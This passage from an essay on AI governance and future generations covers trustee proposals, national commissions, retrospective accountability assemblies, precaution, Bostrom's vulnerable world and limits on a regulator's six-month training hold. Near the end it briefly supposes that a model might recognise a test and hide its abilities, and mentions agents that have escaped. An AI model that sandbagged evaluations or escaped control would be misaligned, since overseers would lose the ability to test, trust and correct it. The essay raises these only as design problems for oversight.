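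Uncertainty is less of a problem for this approach, because the less anyone knows about what people will need in 2200, the more reason there is to leave them able to decide for themselves. The approach also avoids the non-identity problem, because a trustee does not have to show that any particular person would have been better off.

A trustee of this kind would have a clear reason to oppose a permanent AI government, even a competent one, because later citizens could not remove it. She would also worry about AI systems that manipulated voters. But Thompson's theory gives her little guidance about a model that might help someone release a pathogen but would not interfere with elections. It also does not directly explain what would be wrong with extinction, since Thompson assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state to belong to.

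Thompson rejects proposals to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Andrew Dobson's proposal would let members of environmental groups elect these representatives, so those members would have two votes and everyone else one. Kristian Ekeli's would give every citizen a second vote, but the government would have to decide which candidates really cared about the future. If safety organisations could elect part of an AI regulator's board, the regulator would likewise have to decide which of them really cared about safety, because developers could set up their own.

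Thompson would rather put trustees outside ordinary politics, like the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws to protect the common people. The trustees could be experts on a commission or ordinary citizens in an assembly. Experts know more, but they are unlike the people they represent. He prefers the example of British Columbia, where randomly chosen citizens spent months studying electoral systems before recommending a new one. Living voters made the final decision in a 2005 referendum, where about 58 per cent supported the plan, just short of the required 60 per cent.

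Thompson suggests, as possibilities to explore, that his trustees could require a government to publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any damage to later citizens' democratic capacities. They could also temporarily stop an action by the legislature or the executive, subject to review by an independent court. This second power looks like the six-month hold, except that it would restrain a government rather than a company. The trustees might therefore have reason to challenge an AI regulator that tried to make its own powers permanent.

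Thompson admits that future citizens could never hold these trustees to account. He relies instead on the fact that people often come to act as their role requires. He also thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much. That seems right for a commission that writes reports. But an office that could halt the training of a frontier model would give both the developer and its rivals much more reason to try to capture it.

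### Four national bodies

Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, argues that no single design for an office for future generations would suit every country, because political traditions differ so much. Israel, Hungary, Wales and Finland have tried very different designs.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills in many fields, including technology but not defence. He could also delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the office. Members objected to the cost, and many felt the commissioner had too much power to interfere in their work.

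Hungary's parliamentary commissioner for future generations took office in 2008 and dealt mainly with the environment. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and take cases to court. In 2012, as part of a constitutional overhaul, Hungary merged his office into that of the general human rights ombudsman. A deputy ombudsman now speaks for future generations but depends on his superior for most formal action. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, describe the commissioner's office as if it still existed in its original form.

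The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, a post created by a 2015 Act, advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. A public body may reject a recommendation if it has a good reason or finds another way to meet its duty, so Yusuf and colleagues go too far when they write that the commissioner can "ensure compliance". The office can still influence decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway that would have cost well over £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition contributed.

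Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament. It examines the government's regular report on the future and studies new technologies, but it does not usually handle bills.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Strongest power | How they leave office | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | The Knesset | Holding up a bill while preparing an opinion | End of a five-year term | Vacant from 2006, then abolished |
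| Hungary's commissioner | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Taking environmental cases to court | End of a six-year term, or removal by parliament | Merged into another office in 2012 |
| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers | Recommendations that public bodies need a good reason to reject | End of a single seven-year term, or dismissal by ministers if unfit | Still in operation |
| Finland's committee | Parliament, from its own members | Reports and hearings | Voters can remove them at the next election | Permanent since 2000 |

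The two bodies that could delay or challenge other people's decisions lost their independence, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Tyler John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, names excessive formal power as a major reason governments repeal such institutions. Four cases are too few to prove this, especially as Hungary was rewriting its whole constitution at the time. Weak institutions don't always survive either. John praises the US Office of Technology Assessment, which had no formal powers. In a 1990 study, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful, but Congress stopped funding it five years later.

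AI has been a small part of these bodies' work. Members of the Finnish committee questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at a hearing in 2021. None of the four bodies has had a mandate to stop a company from training a model. Yusuf and colleagues recommend a Global AI Foresight Network to connect international work on AI with work on future generations. Its members might, for example, describe a well-governed future and work backwards to the policies needed to reach it. That could help a proxy decide what to ask for, but it would not give her any authority to require it.

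A country that wanted both a proxy for future generations and a six-month hold would probably do better not to let the proxy order the hold. A regulator who answered to the legislature could order it, while the proxy could see the evidence, publish an opinion and require the regulator to reply. The proxy would then make fewer enemies, and the regulator could not defend a bad decision by claiming that future generations wanted it.

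### Rewards from later judges

John reports in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* that researchers have found no relationship between people's age and their willingness to support long-term policies. This weakens the case for the seemingly simpler option of giving more power to the young, who will live with the results for longer. John would rather change decision-makers' incentives.

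His proposal, retrospective accountability, works as follows:

1. The government chooses between 100 and 600 citizens by lot to serve in a futures assembly for a single term of three to five years, on a salary like a legislator's.
2. They spend about a year learning from experts and judging the assembly that served thirty years earlier. Their verdict decides the size of its members' pension bonuses.
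3. For the rest of their term they commission research and advise the government. Independent archivists record what they decide and why.
4. Thirty years later, a new assembly judges them in the same way.

The assembly's members have a reason to think thirty years ahead, because people living then will decide their bonuses. They should look even further ahead, because those judges will want bonuses too, and will earn them partly by making decisions that the next assembly considers good. So an assembly in 2030 has to satisfy one in 2060, which has to satisfy one in 2090, and so on.

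The scheme can fail if people know when it will end. The last assembly has no bonus to lose, so it may reward its predecessors regardless of what they did. The assembly before it can predict this and may stop trying, and each earlier assembly may do the same. John thinks a fair-minded final assembly could prevent this, much as juries usually take their job seriously without being paid for the right verdict. Alternatively, the scheme could have no fixed end, so that no assembly would know it was the last.

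The economist Charlotte Siegmann's proof, in an appendix to the paper, gives a condition for the open-ended version to work:

γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is how much a judge values giving her predecessors a dollar, compared with having it herself. δ is the share of her own future bonus that she discounts because she is impatient, might die first, or expects the government to repeal the scheme. If the condition holds, the threat of losing her own bonus can keep her from awarding undeserved ones.

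Suppose she discounts money by 3 per cent a year, so that a dollar in thirty years is worth 41 cents to her now. Suppose also that she has an 80 per cent chance of living to collect it and the scheme has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. These figures are illustrative:

0.41 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23

If giving away a dollar is worth 10 cents to her, the condition holds, because 0.1 is less than 0.23. But if the scheme has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, her promised dollar is worth less than 7 cents and the condition fails. Each bonus for honest judging would then have to be about 50 per cent larger than the one before, and after ten rounds the bonus would be more than fifty times its original size.

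Even when the condition holds, the assemblies might settle on rewarding everyone regardless of merit. John expects the assemblies' official purpose and the threat of repeal to steer them towards the long term. He acknowledges that nobody has tried such a scheme, and doubts that it could make people care about the next million years, as opposed to the next hundred or thousand.

The proposal has the same weakness as legal liability against the worst AI outcomes, because extinction would leave no judges and lock-in would let the new rulers appoint them. Those rulers could pay bonuses to the people who had let them take power. Later judges might also reward an assembly that gambled with humanity's survival and got lucky, because of the benefits that followed. Judging members by what they knew at the time, instead of by how things turned out, would help prevent rewards for lucky gambles, but it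 wouldn't stop new rulers from rewarding their allies. John leaves open which standard to use.

The assembly could still be useful for slower damage. Members who failed to notice that AI was weakening elections, for example, might have to answer to people who had lived with the consequences. But it would take thirty years to find out whether a regulator's proxy had done her job, and an AI developer may release dozens of models in that time.

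### Speaking as residents of 2060

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed Future Design, a method that can be used now. Some participants in a discussion imagine that they live in the future and argue from that position.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory game, described in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three chose between two sums of money to divide among themselves. The larger sum was 900 yen more, but taking it reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. In some groups, one member had the job of speaking for those who would come later. Groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60 per cent of the time when someone had this role and 28 per cent when nobody did.

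In 2015 residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, used a similar method to plan for 2060. Some groups discussed the town's future as present-day residents, and others imagined they were living in 2060. The two sides then negotiated over which policies to adopt.

Similarly, John reports that when researchers in the same research programme asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, a sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. This suggests that people can take a proxy's role seriously rather than merely repeat their own opinions.

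The laboratory game posed a much easier choice than AI policy does. Participants knew exactly how much the larger sum would cost the next group, and the stakes were small. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. People imagining life in 2060 in a discussion about AI would still have to rely on today's uncertain evidence about what a model might do.

For the six-month hold, the method would probably favour caution, because a short delay today would hardly matter to people in 2060. The imagined town would not include the patients who would die waiting for a medicine. A fair exercise would therefore also need to represent those patients, who are alive today and can speak for themselves.

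### AI companies as trustees

Some AI developers already use language that suggests a duty to everyone. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal language of trusteeship. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan argues that technology executives who warn of extinction while racing to build superintelligence have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". He says this role makes them seem indispensable, helps to justify enormous investment and lets them deflect democratic oversight. Each company can also say that if it slowed down, someone less responsible would get there first. In his view, people who accept this reasoning stop asking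 whether anyone should build superintelligence and leave a small group of technologists to determine the future.

His best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power of a trustee, but it could not make its decision hold against the company's employees and main investor.

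O'Sullivan goes further and says the whole enterprise is about profit and Anthropic's caution is "safety theatre". Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next model counts against that, but his main complaint does not depend on executives' motives. Even a sincere developer would have a conflict of interest, because it would decide how much risk other people should bear for the sake of its own product.

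Trust law has ways of dealing with such conflicts. A trustee normally may not profit from the position without permission, has to show the accounts to the beneficiaries, and can lose the job if a court finds serious misconduct. People not yet born cannot inspect OpenAI's accounts or sue it, and no judge supervises its duty to humanity on their behalf. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a real trust, because the trustees do not gain when the company does. Still, they choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent.

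A developer may take future generations seriously and know more about its models than any regulator does, but its own judgement cannot settle what later people would accept. A company that wanted to be believed could let an outside proxy for them examine its safety evidence and publish an opinion the company could not edit. METR's investigation at OpenAI did part of this, but OpenAI set the terms.

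## What limits would stop such oversight from becoming open-ended power?

A power to order six-month holds could keep growing even if everyone who used it was honest. Most public powers meet resistance from the people they are supposed to help. Patients complain when a drug agency is slow, and drivers object when a speed limit seems too low. But the people of 2200 cannot tell a regulator that she has done enough. Andre Santos Campos points out on Edinburgh University Press's blog that no new institution can change this, because no information travels back from the future.

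The stakes also have no obvious upper limit. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. A regulator who could count all of them could defend even a measure that killed a million living people by claiming that it reduced extinction risk by an amount too small to measure.

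Success is also nearly invisible. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without oversight, and that the regulator does not know whether her holds halve it or do nothing. Then ten years pass without a catastrophe. The record is more likely if the holds work, but only by this factor:

(0.995 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.05

If she began 50 per cent confident in her holds, she should now be about 51 per cent confident. She could truthfully tell the legislature that nothing had gone wrong while she was in charge, but that would be very weak evidence that she had achieved anything.

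The danger also has no clear end, such as the surrender that ends a war or the fall in cases that ends an epidemic. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and the reasons for holding back one model usually apply to the next. Training is getting cheaper too. If a model capable enough to trigger oversight costs $1 billion to train today, and that cost falls by two-thirds every year, it would cost about $1.4 million after six years. A regulator that began with a handful of large companies might then have to watch thousands of small ones.

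### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an influential early case for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes the book as the accepted theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used that term. Jonas thought that modern technology had for the first time made it conceivable for people to destroy humanity, and that ethics therefore needed a new rule. One version is: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He also held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

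The ban on gambling ignores both the probability of disaster and the benefits given up to avoid it. Read literally, it would forbid training a model that had a one in a billion chance of ending humanity, whatever diseases the model might cure. It would also forbid the six-month hold, since the hold has a tiny chance of giving the lead to a reckless developer who then ends humanity.

Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" for finding out what needs protecting. People know what they don't want much sooner than what they do want, so they should imagine how things could go terribly wrong and notice what they recoil from. He thought people had to cultivate this fear deliberately, because the fate of strangers in the distant future does not frighten anyone naturally. The imagined disasters only had to be possible, since he used them to discover moral principles and not to predict events. But he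 also drew a practical rule from the exercise, that people should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss, because predictions are unreliable and the stakes are so high.

Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock people who warned of a disaster that didn't happen: "To have been wrong may be their merit." He was right that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. But a useless warning looks the same afterwards, so a regulator could use his defence for every hold she ordered.

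Jonas doubted that people in rich societies would voluntarily consume less for later generations. He wondered whether a reformed Marxist state could impose the necessary sacrifices better than a liberal capitalist one, and wrote that a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might be needed. He also considered Plato's "noble lie", in which rulers deceive people for the common good.

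Jonas seriously qualified all this. He assumed that continuing on the same course would lead to universal catastrophe, and he treated deception as a last resort. He also discussed the practical difficulties communist states would face. He wanted change to come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and said the better hope was that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside nevertheless finds eco-authoritarianism in the book, and *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* presents his ethics as leading to a defence of total government control. Dinneen thinks these critics miss the purpose of the passages on tyranny. On his reading, Jonas wants to get people to act while they still have a choice by describing the harsh government that delay would make necessary.

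Dinneen's reading fits Jonas's preference for free choice, but it would do little to restrain an official who believed the emergency had already begun. That official would find in Jonas both a reason to use force and some licence to exaggerate. The licence to exaggerate is more dangerous, because courts and voters can restrain an official only if she tells them the truth about what she knows.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

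Forty years after Jonas, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this phrase for the world as it is now, in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation includes anything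 at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive group. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be over 8,200 people. If each of them could destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. The need for near-perfect reliability turns a limited aim into surveillance of everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that it would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Some technologies would also require strong global governance, since one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

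Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He makes no overall judgement about surveillance or world government, and warns that his brief treatment of the objections does not mean they are weak. The dangers he lists include a captured world government that never allowed an alternative and despots who could protect themselves against rebellion. He also says his argument supports preventive policing only of acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of.

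Nearly everyone wants the police to stop a person from destroying a city, but training a large model is a lawful business that many people support. Bostrom's case for preventive policing therefore doesn't justify holding back a developer who has no destructive aim. His case for global governance also covers regulating races to develop dangerous technologies. He says that, in theory, a single superpower could provide this governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, which someone who feared lock-in would find hard to accept.

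The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too much on governance. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) go further in *Democratising Risk* and criticise the whole field of existential risk studies. They argue that its most influential approach depends on a moral outlook few people share, neglects the dangers of exceptional measures, and lends itself to "securitisation", the treatment of an issue as a security threat outside normal politics. They would separate the study of human extinction from longtermist ethics and make the field's policy recommendations more democratic. Their objection is powerful against a small group of experts deciding for everyone how much liberty to give up, but it would have less force against a hold that a legislature had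 debated and could repeal.

In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. The concern does not depend on his theology, since the fear of extinction would give anyone who wanted unlimited power an excellent argument for it. Thiel has a stake in the debate, because he invests in technology companies and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies. His warning also gives no reason to think that a national regulator with authority over a few developers would grow into a world government, or that nobody could stop it on the way.

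### Does governing for the future replace democracy?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that longtermist government is incompatible with democracy. Their target is institutional longtermism, the view that people who evaluate laws and public bodies should often give significant weight to very long-term effects. They say that it requires:

1. Permanence. Voters must be unable to abolish the institution, because a project lasting several decades could not survive repeated changes of government.
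2. Irreversibility. Later majorities must be unable to undo its decisions, for example because a change to AI safety rules would need a 90 per cent vote.
3. Expert rule. Specialists in subjects such as AI safety and population ethics must decide, because most voters and politicians lack the knowledge.
4. Insulation. Officials need guaranteed budgets and long terms, perhaps of 20 years, because living people pay the costs now and may never see the benefits.
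5. Priority for the future. When interests conflict, those of future people must win, because there could be so many of them.

Gregory and Maheshwari then apply their Substitution Test. In a democracy, as they describe it, officials regularly face the voters, later majorities can change course, rulers answer to people who live alongside them, and the future stays open to dispute. They replace each of these features with its longtermist counterpart and ask whether the result is still a democracy. They accept that democracies already contain some long-lived bodies, such as the US Supreme Court. But a country that made every substitution could keep holding elections in which voters decided very little. They allow that humanity's survival might justify this loss of democratic control, and deny only that anyone can have both survival and democracy.

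The argument depends heavily on the word "requires". A reader of the essay replied that a pure longtermist might want these five features but doesn't need them, because a policy that an ordinary majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. Campaigners for animal welfare might also like laws that nobody could repeal, yet animal welfare is compatible with democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari seem wrong to claim that even a moderate concern for the long term leads to all five requirements. A government that spent a tenth of its budget on the distant future would be giving it significant weight, and voters could still decide everything else and change that share at the next election.

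Schmidt and Barrett make the opposite case, though as a research agenda rather than a finished defence. Anyone worried about permanent mistakes has good reason to want institutions that can notice and correct errors. They therefore suggest making institutions better at improving themselves, through experiments and learning, instead of entrenching a blueprint. They think free societies are less likely to lock in disputed values. They also cite an attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, which found a strong correlation with democracy, though this may partly reflect wealth.

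The two sides also disagree about experts. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that perhaps nobody is very good at predicting a policy's long-term effects, in which case a diverse group might do better than a panel of specialists. Gregory and Maheshwari answer that an AI safety researcher understands technical risks better than the average legislator. She surely does, but she cannot determine from that knowledge how much living people should sacrifice to reduce those risks.

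Schmidt and Barrett's defence of democracy has a weakness. They report the philosopher John Halstead's claim that nearly all major theories of democracy would permit another procedure if it gave better results and the moral stakes were high enough. If the stakes in AI policy always count as enormous, democracy is safe only as long as it seems to give the best results. They also discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that climate change may be a continuing emergency, in which governments can legitimately use powers that would normally be illegitimate. Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to reject this, and say that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm longtermists because it could lead to lock-in. That is a good reply, but it would restrain officials only if they recognised in time that they had become the danger themselves.

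Oversight with clear limits needs very little of what Gregory and Maheshwari describe. The six-month hold ends automatically, so it is neither permanent nor irreversible. It also doesn't require giving future generations priority, because on fairly ordinary estimates of the risk it could be worthwhile for living people alone. Experts do need to run the tests, but the legislature can decide which results matter. The regulator also needs a little protection from political pressure, so that a developer with political friends cannot have it dismissed in the middle of an investigation. Many drug regulators and central banks have this much protection, and legislatures can still change their powers.

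Their argument is more convincing against a halt of many years. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take a long slowdown and probably an international agreement, governments would have to keep the policy going through several elections and bind one another to it. Even then, they could include a right to leave, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice.

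### Conditions from food and trade law

In 2000 the European Commission published a communication on when European authorities may rely on the precautionary principle. They must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the scientific evidence as far as they can. Any measure they take must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, review the measure as new evidence arrives, and be able to say who must produce that evidence. The Commission added that the principle can never justify an arbitrary decision.

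The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a narrower rule. A country must normally base its restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, it may adopt a provisional measure based on available information, but it must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 1999 the organisation's Appellate Body ruled against Japan, which had required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit. It found that Japan had not sought the evidence it needed and that about four years was too long to go without a proper review.

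Under both sets of conditions, a government that acts before there is proof takes on a duty to look for it. That idea suits AI well, although neither set was written for AI. But a duty to review a measure does not guarantee that the measure will end. In 2003 the European Union described its ban on five growth hormones for cattle as provisional, and more than twenty years later the ban is still in force.

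### Eight limits and the abuses they prevent

Without a defined trigger, a regulator could use the hold against a company whose owner had criticised the government, or against a product that merely made people uneasy. The legislature should therefore state in advance which measured ability allows the regulator to act. New models will have abilities that nobody predicted, so the regulator will sometimes want a new trigger. She could propose one, but it should not apply until the legislature approves it.

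A standard of evidence prevents the overseer from acting on a single doubtful test. Suppose that 50 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so if every flagged model were held, about two-thirds of those held would be safe. If a second, independent test had to agree, only about 50 models would be held, and roughly four-fifths of them would be dangerous. However, nearly ten dangerous models would get through instead of five. In practice the tests might share a flaw, which would make the second one less useful. A weaker standard would be enough for an audit, because a mistaken audit does much less harm than a mistaken hold.

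Regulators also have an incentive to impose stricter measures than they need, because people would blame them for allowing a disaster but hardly anyone would blame them for preventing the discovery of a cure. A rule requiring the least restrictive means would make them consider audits, stricter isolation or limits on release before they stopped training. They should also ask whether the developer could continue some of the work, such as a separate system for designing drugs. The Commission's communication accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, so regulators could still use the strongest measures under this rule if they explained why nothing milder would work.

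Publishing reasons makes it harder for a regulator to exaggerate a danger or favour one developer over another. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposes that US agencies justify their policies on extreme risks with both a cost-benefit calculation and an explanation in words. He argues that having to give reasons makes officials think more carefully and consult outside experts more closely. If the regulator also published her plan for the six-month hold, others could check afterwards whether the tests took place and whether the developer fixed the faults they revealed. This would be much better evidence of success than the absence of a catastrophe. The public version could omit details that would help hackers or rivals, but a court and a legislative committee should see everything.

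An appeal to a court would prevent the regulator from being the only judge of her own decisions. It would have to be fast, since an ordinary lawsuit could easily last longer than the hold. Judges can decide whether a model met the trigger and whether the regulator considered milder measures, but they are not equipped to estimate the chance of extinction. If only developers could appeal, the regulator might avoid appeals by never ordering a hold. People whom a dangerous model would put at risk should also be able to challenge a refusal to act, and patients should be able to challenge a hold that would deprive them of a treatment.

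A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the power need a majority, rather than those who want to repeal it. Legislators may still renew it out of habit or fear. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and extended it six times. By the time it ended in 2017, parliament had moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. A renewal vote on AI holds should therefore follow an independent report on how the regulator has used them.

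The regulator must also be unable to widen its own mandate. Otherwise a power meant to prevent extinction and lock-in could spread to job losses, offensive content and political speech, each of which someone could describe as a threat to the future. The US Patriot Act let investigators obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism inquiry. In secret orders, a court accepted that this covered the telephone records of nearly everyone in the country. The public found out in 2013 through Edward Snowden's leaks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. An AI law should therefore list the harms it covers and allow only the legislature to add to them. It should also apply to the government's own models, because a government that could restrict everyone else's AI while leaving its own unrestricted would be well placed to keep power permanently.

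Finally, the regulator should not be allowed to justify a hold by appealing to unlimited numbers of future people. She could count the living and perhaps ten later generations, but not 10^14 people. This rule limits what officials may do with an argument that nobody can check, so it can stand even if, as longtermists will object, the eleventh generation matters as much as the tenth. Courts likewise exclude some relevant evidence because it is too likely to mislead a jury. Phillips-Robins is wary of calculations that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, although he also tells agencies not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. A regulator can respect both points by investigating an unlikely disaster and explaining why it worries her, without multiplying its probability by trillions of lives.

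### Applying the limits to the six-month hold

A law that created the hold could turn these limits into rules like the following. The particular numbers are only illustrations.

| Limit | Rule for the six-month hold |
|---|---|
| Defined trigger | The model breaks into well-defended systems without human help in a test named in the law |
| Standard of evidence | Two independent teams get this result, and the regulator describes a plausible route to severe and lasting harm |
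| Least restrictive means | She shows why an audit, stricter isolation or a limit on release would not be enough |
| Published reasons | Within a week she names the planned tests and the results that would end the hold early |
| Appeal to a court | A judge rules within 30 days, and the hold continues in the meantime |
| Sunset clause | Each order ends after six months, and the power itself after three years unless the legislature renews it |
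| Fixed mandate | The law covers extinction, lock-in and damage of similar gravity, and only the legislature can add to the list |
| No unlimited numbers | The regulator counts living people and at most ten later generations |

The most tempting way around these rules would be to renew a six-month hold whenever it expired, on the grounds that the model still met the trigger. Repeated renewals could amount to a permanent ban, so a second order for the same model should require new evidence and a vote of the legislature. The regulator's power could also grow as training becomes cheaper. If thousands of small firms could build a model that met the trigger, the regulator might want to monitor all their computers, and the legislature would have to decide openly whether the danger justified that much surveillance.

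Some of these rules would let dangerous models through. A developer could train its model to do badly on the named test, or the model might recognise the test and hide its abilities. The law could treat deliberate concealment as meeting the trigger, but this would work only if the regulator discovered it. The rules also depend on judges and legislators who are independent of the government. They would make it harder for an elected government to use AI oversight as a tool of control, but would do little against one that already ignored its courts.

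### If the power lapses too soon

Bostrom raises the most serious difficulty for a sunset clause, which is that a new danger might leave only days or hours to respond, and governments cannot build a reliable system of control in that time. Even when everyone recognises a threat, agreement can take decades, as it did with nuclear disarmament during the Cold War. If the legislature let the hold expire in a quiet year and a developer trained an extremely dangerous model the year after, the regulator might see the danger clearly but have no authority to stop it.

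The cost of such gaps can be estimated roughly. Suppose the power comes up for renewal every three years, has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each time, and takes a year to restore. It would then be missing for about 3 per cent of the time:

(0.1 × 1) ÷ (3 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.03

If the hold would otherwise reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the sunset clause would shrink that reduction by about 0.003 points. The clause would still be worth having if a permanent power increased the chance of lock-in by more than 0.003 points, assuming that the two outcomes are equally bad. The calculation probably underestimates the protection lost, because lapses would not happen at random. Legislators are most likely to drop the power after a long quiet period or heavy lobbying, when developers may be least careful.

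Bostrom suggests building a system of surveillance in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. He thinks safeguards could reduce the danger, such as requiring permission from several independent parties before the system would work.

A milder version would suit AI better. The government could keep its testing laboratories, trained staff and secure contacts with developers, and let only the authority to order holds expire. A few testing laboratories would be far less useful to a dictator than cameras worn by everyone. The law could require the renewal vote a year before the power ends, so that the power would lapse only if legislators chose to let it. The law could also let the regulator stop a model for two weeks in an emergency while the legislature decided what to do. A six-month hold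 on training would be the wrong response to agents that had already escaped, because someone would have to shut them down within hours.

Bostrom also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period may prevent a more dangerous one that frightened people would start in a crisis. This is a good reason to pass a limited law early. If a government has no lawful way to stop a dangerous model, it may improvise one after a disaster, when few people will insist on appeals or expiry dates. But no arrangement can guarantee both that a power will be available when people need it and that they can always revoke it. Legislators who can end the hold will sometimes end it at the wrong time, and that mistake could do very serious harm.

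## How do current AI rules and proposals compare with those limits?

The main frontier AI laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to assess dangers, disclose them and report accidents. They do not let a regulator order anything like the six-month hold. Proposals in bills, essays and draft agreements would let governments slow or stop AI development, but none had become law by December 2026.

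### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model because of its abilities, autonomy or reach, for example if at least 10,000 businesses in the Union have access to it. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what, apart from size and number of business users, would lead the Commission to add a model.

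Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so, like a licence required only for release, it probably would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

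California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for the largest developers.

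SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Extinction would qualify. Lock-in might not, because a small group with an obedient AI system could take permanent control of a country while killing few people and destroying little property. The gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would also be hard to fit into the definition, since no single incident causes it.

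New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, it would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give developers with a certificate a defence if they were sued for injury or damage. This would give developers a reason to accept audits, but they could also look for the most lenient certifier.

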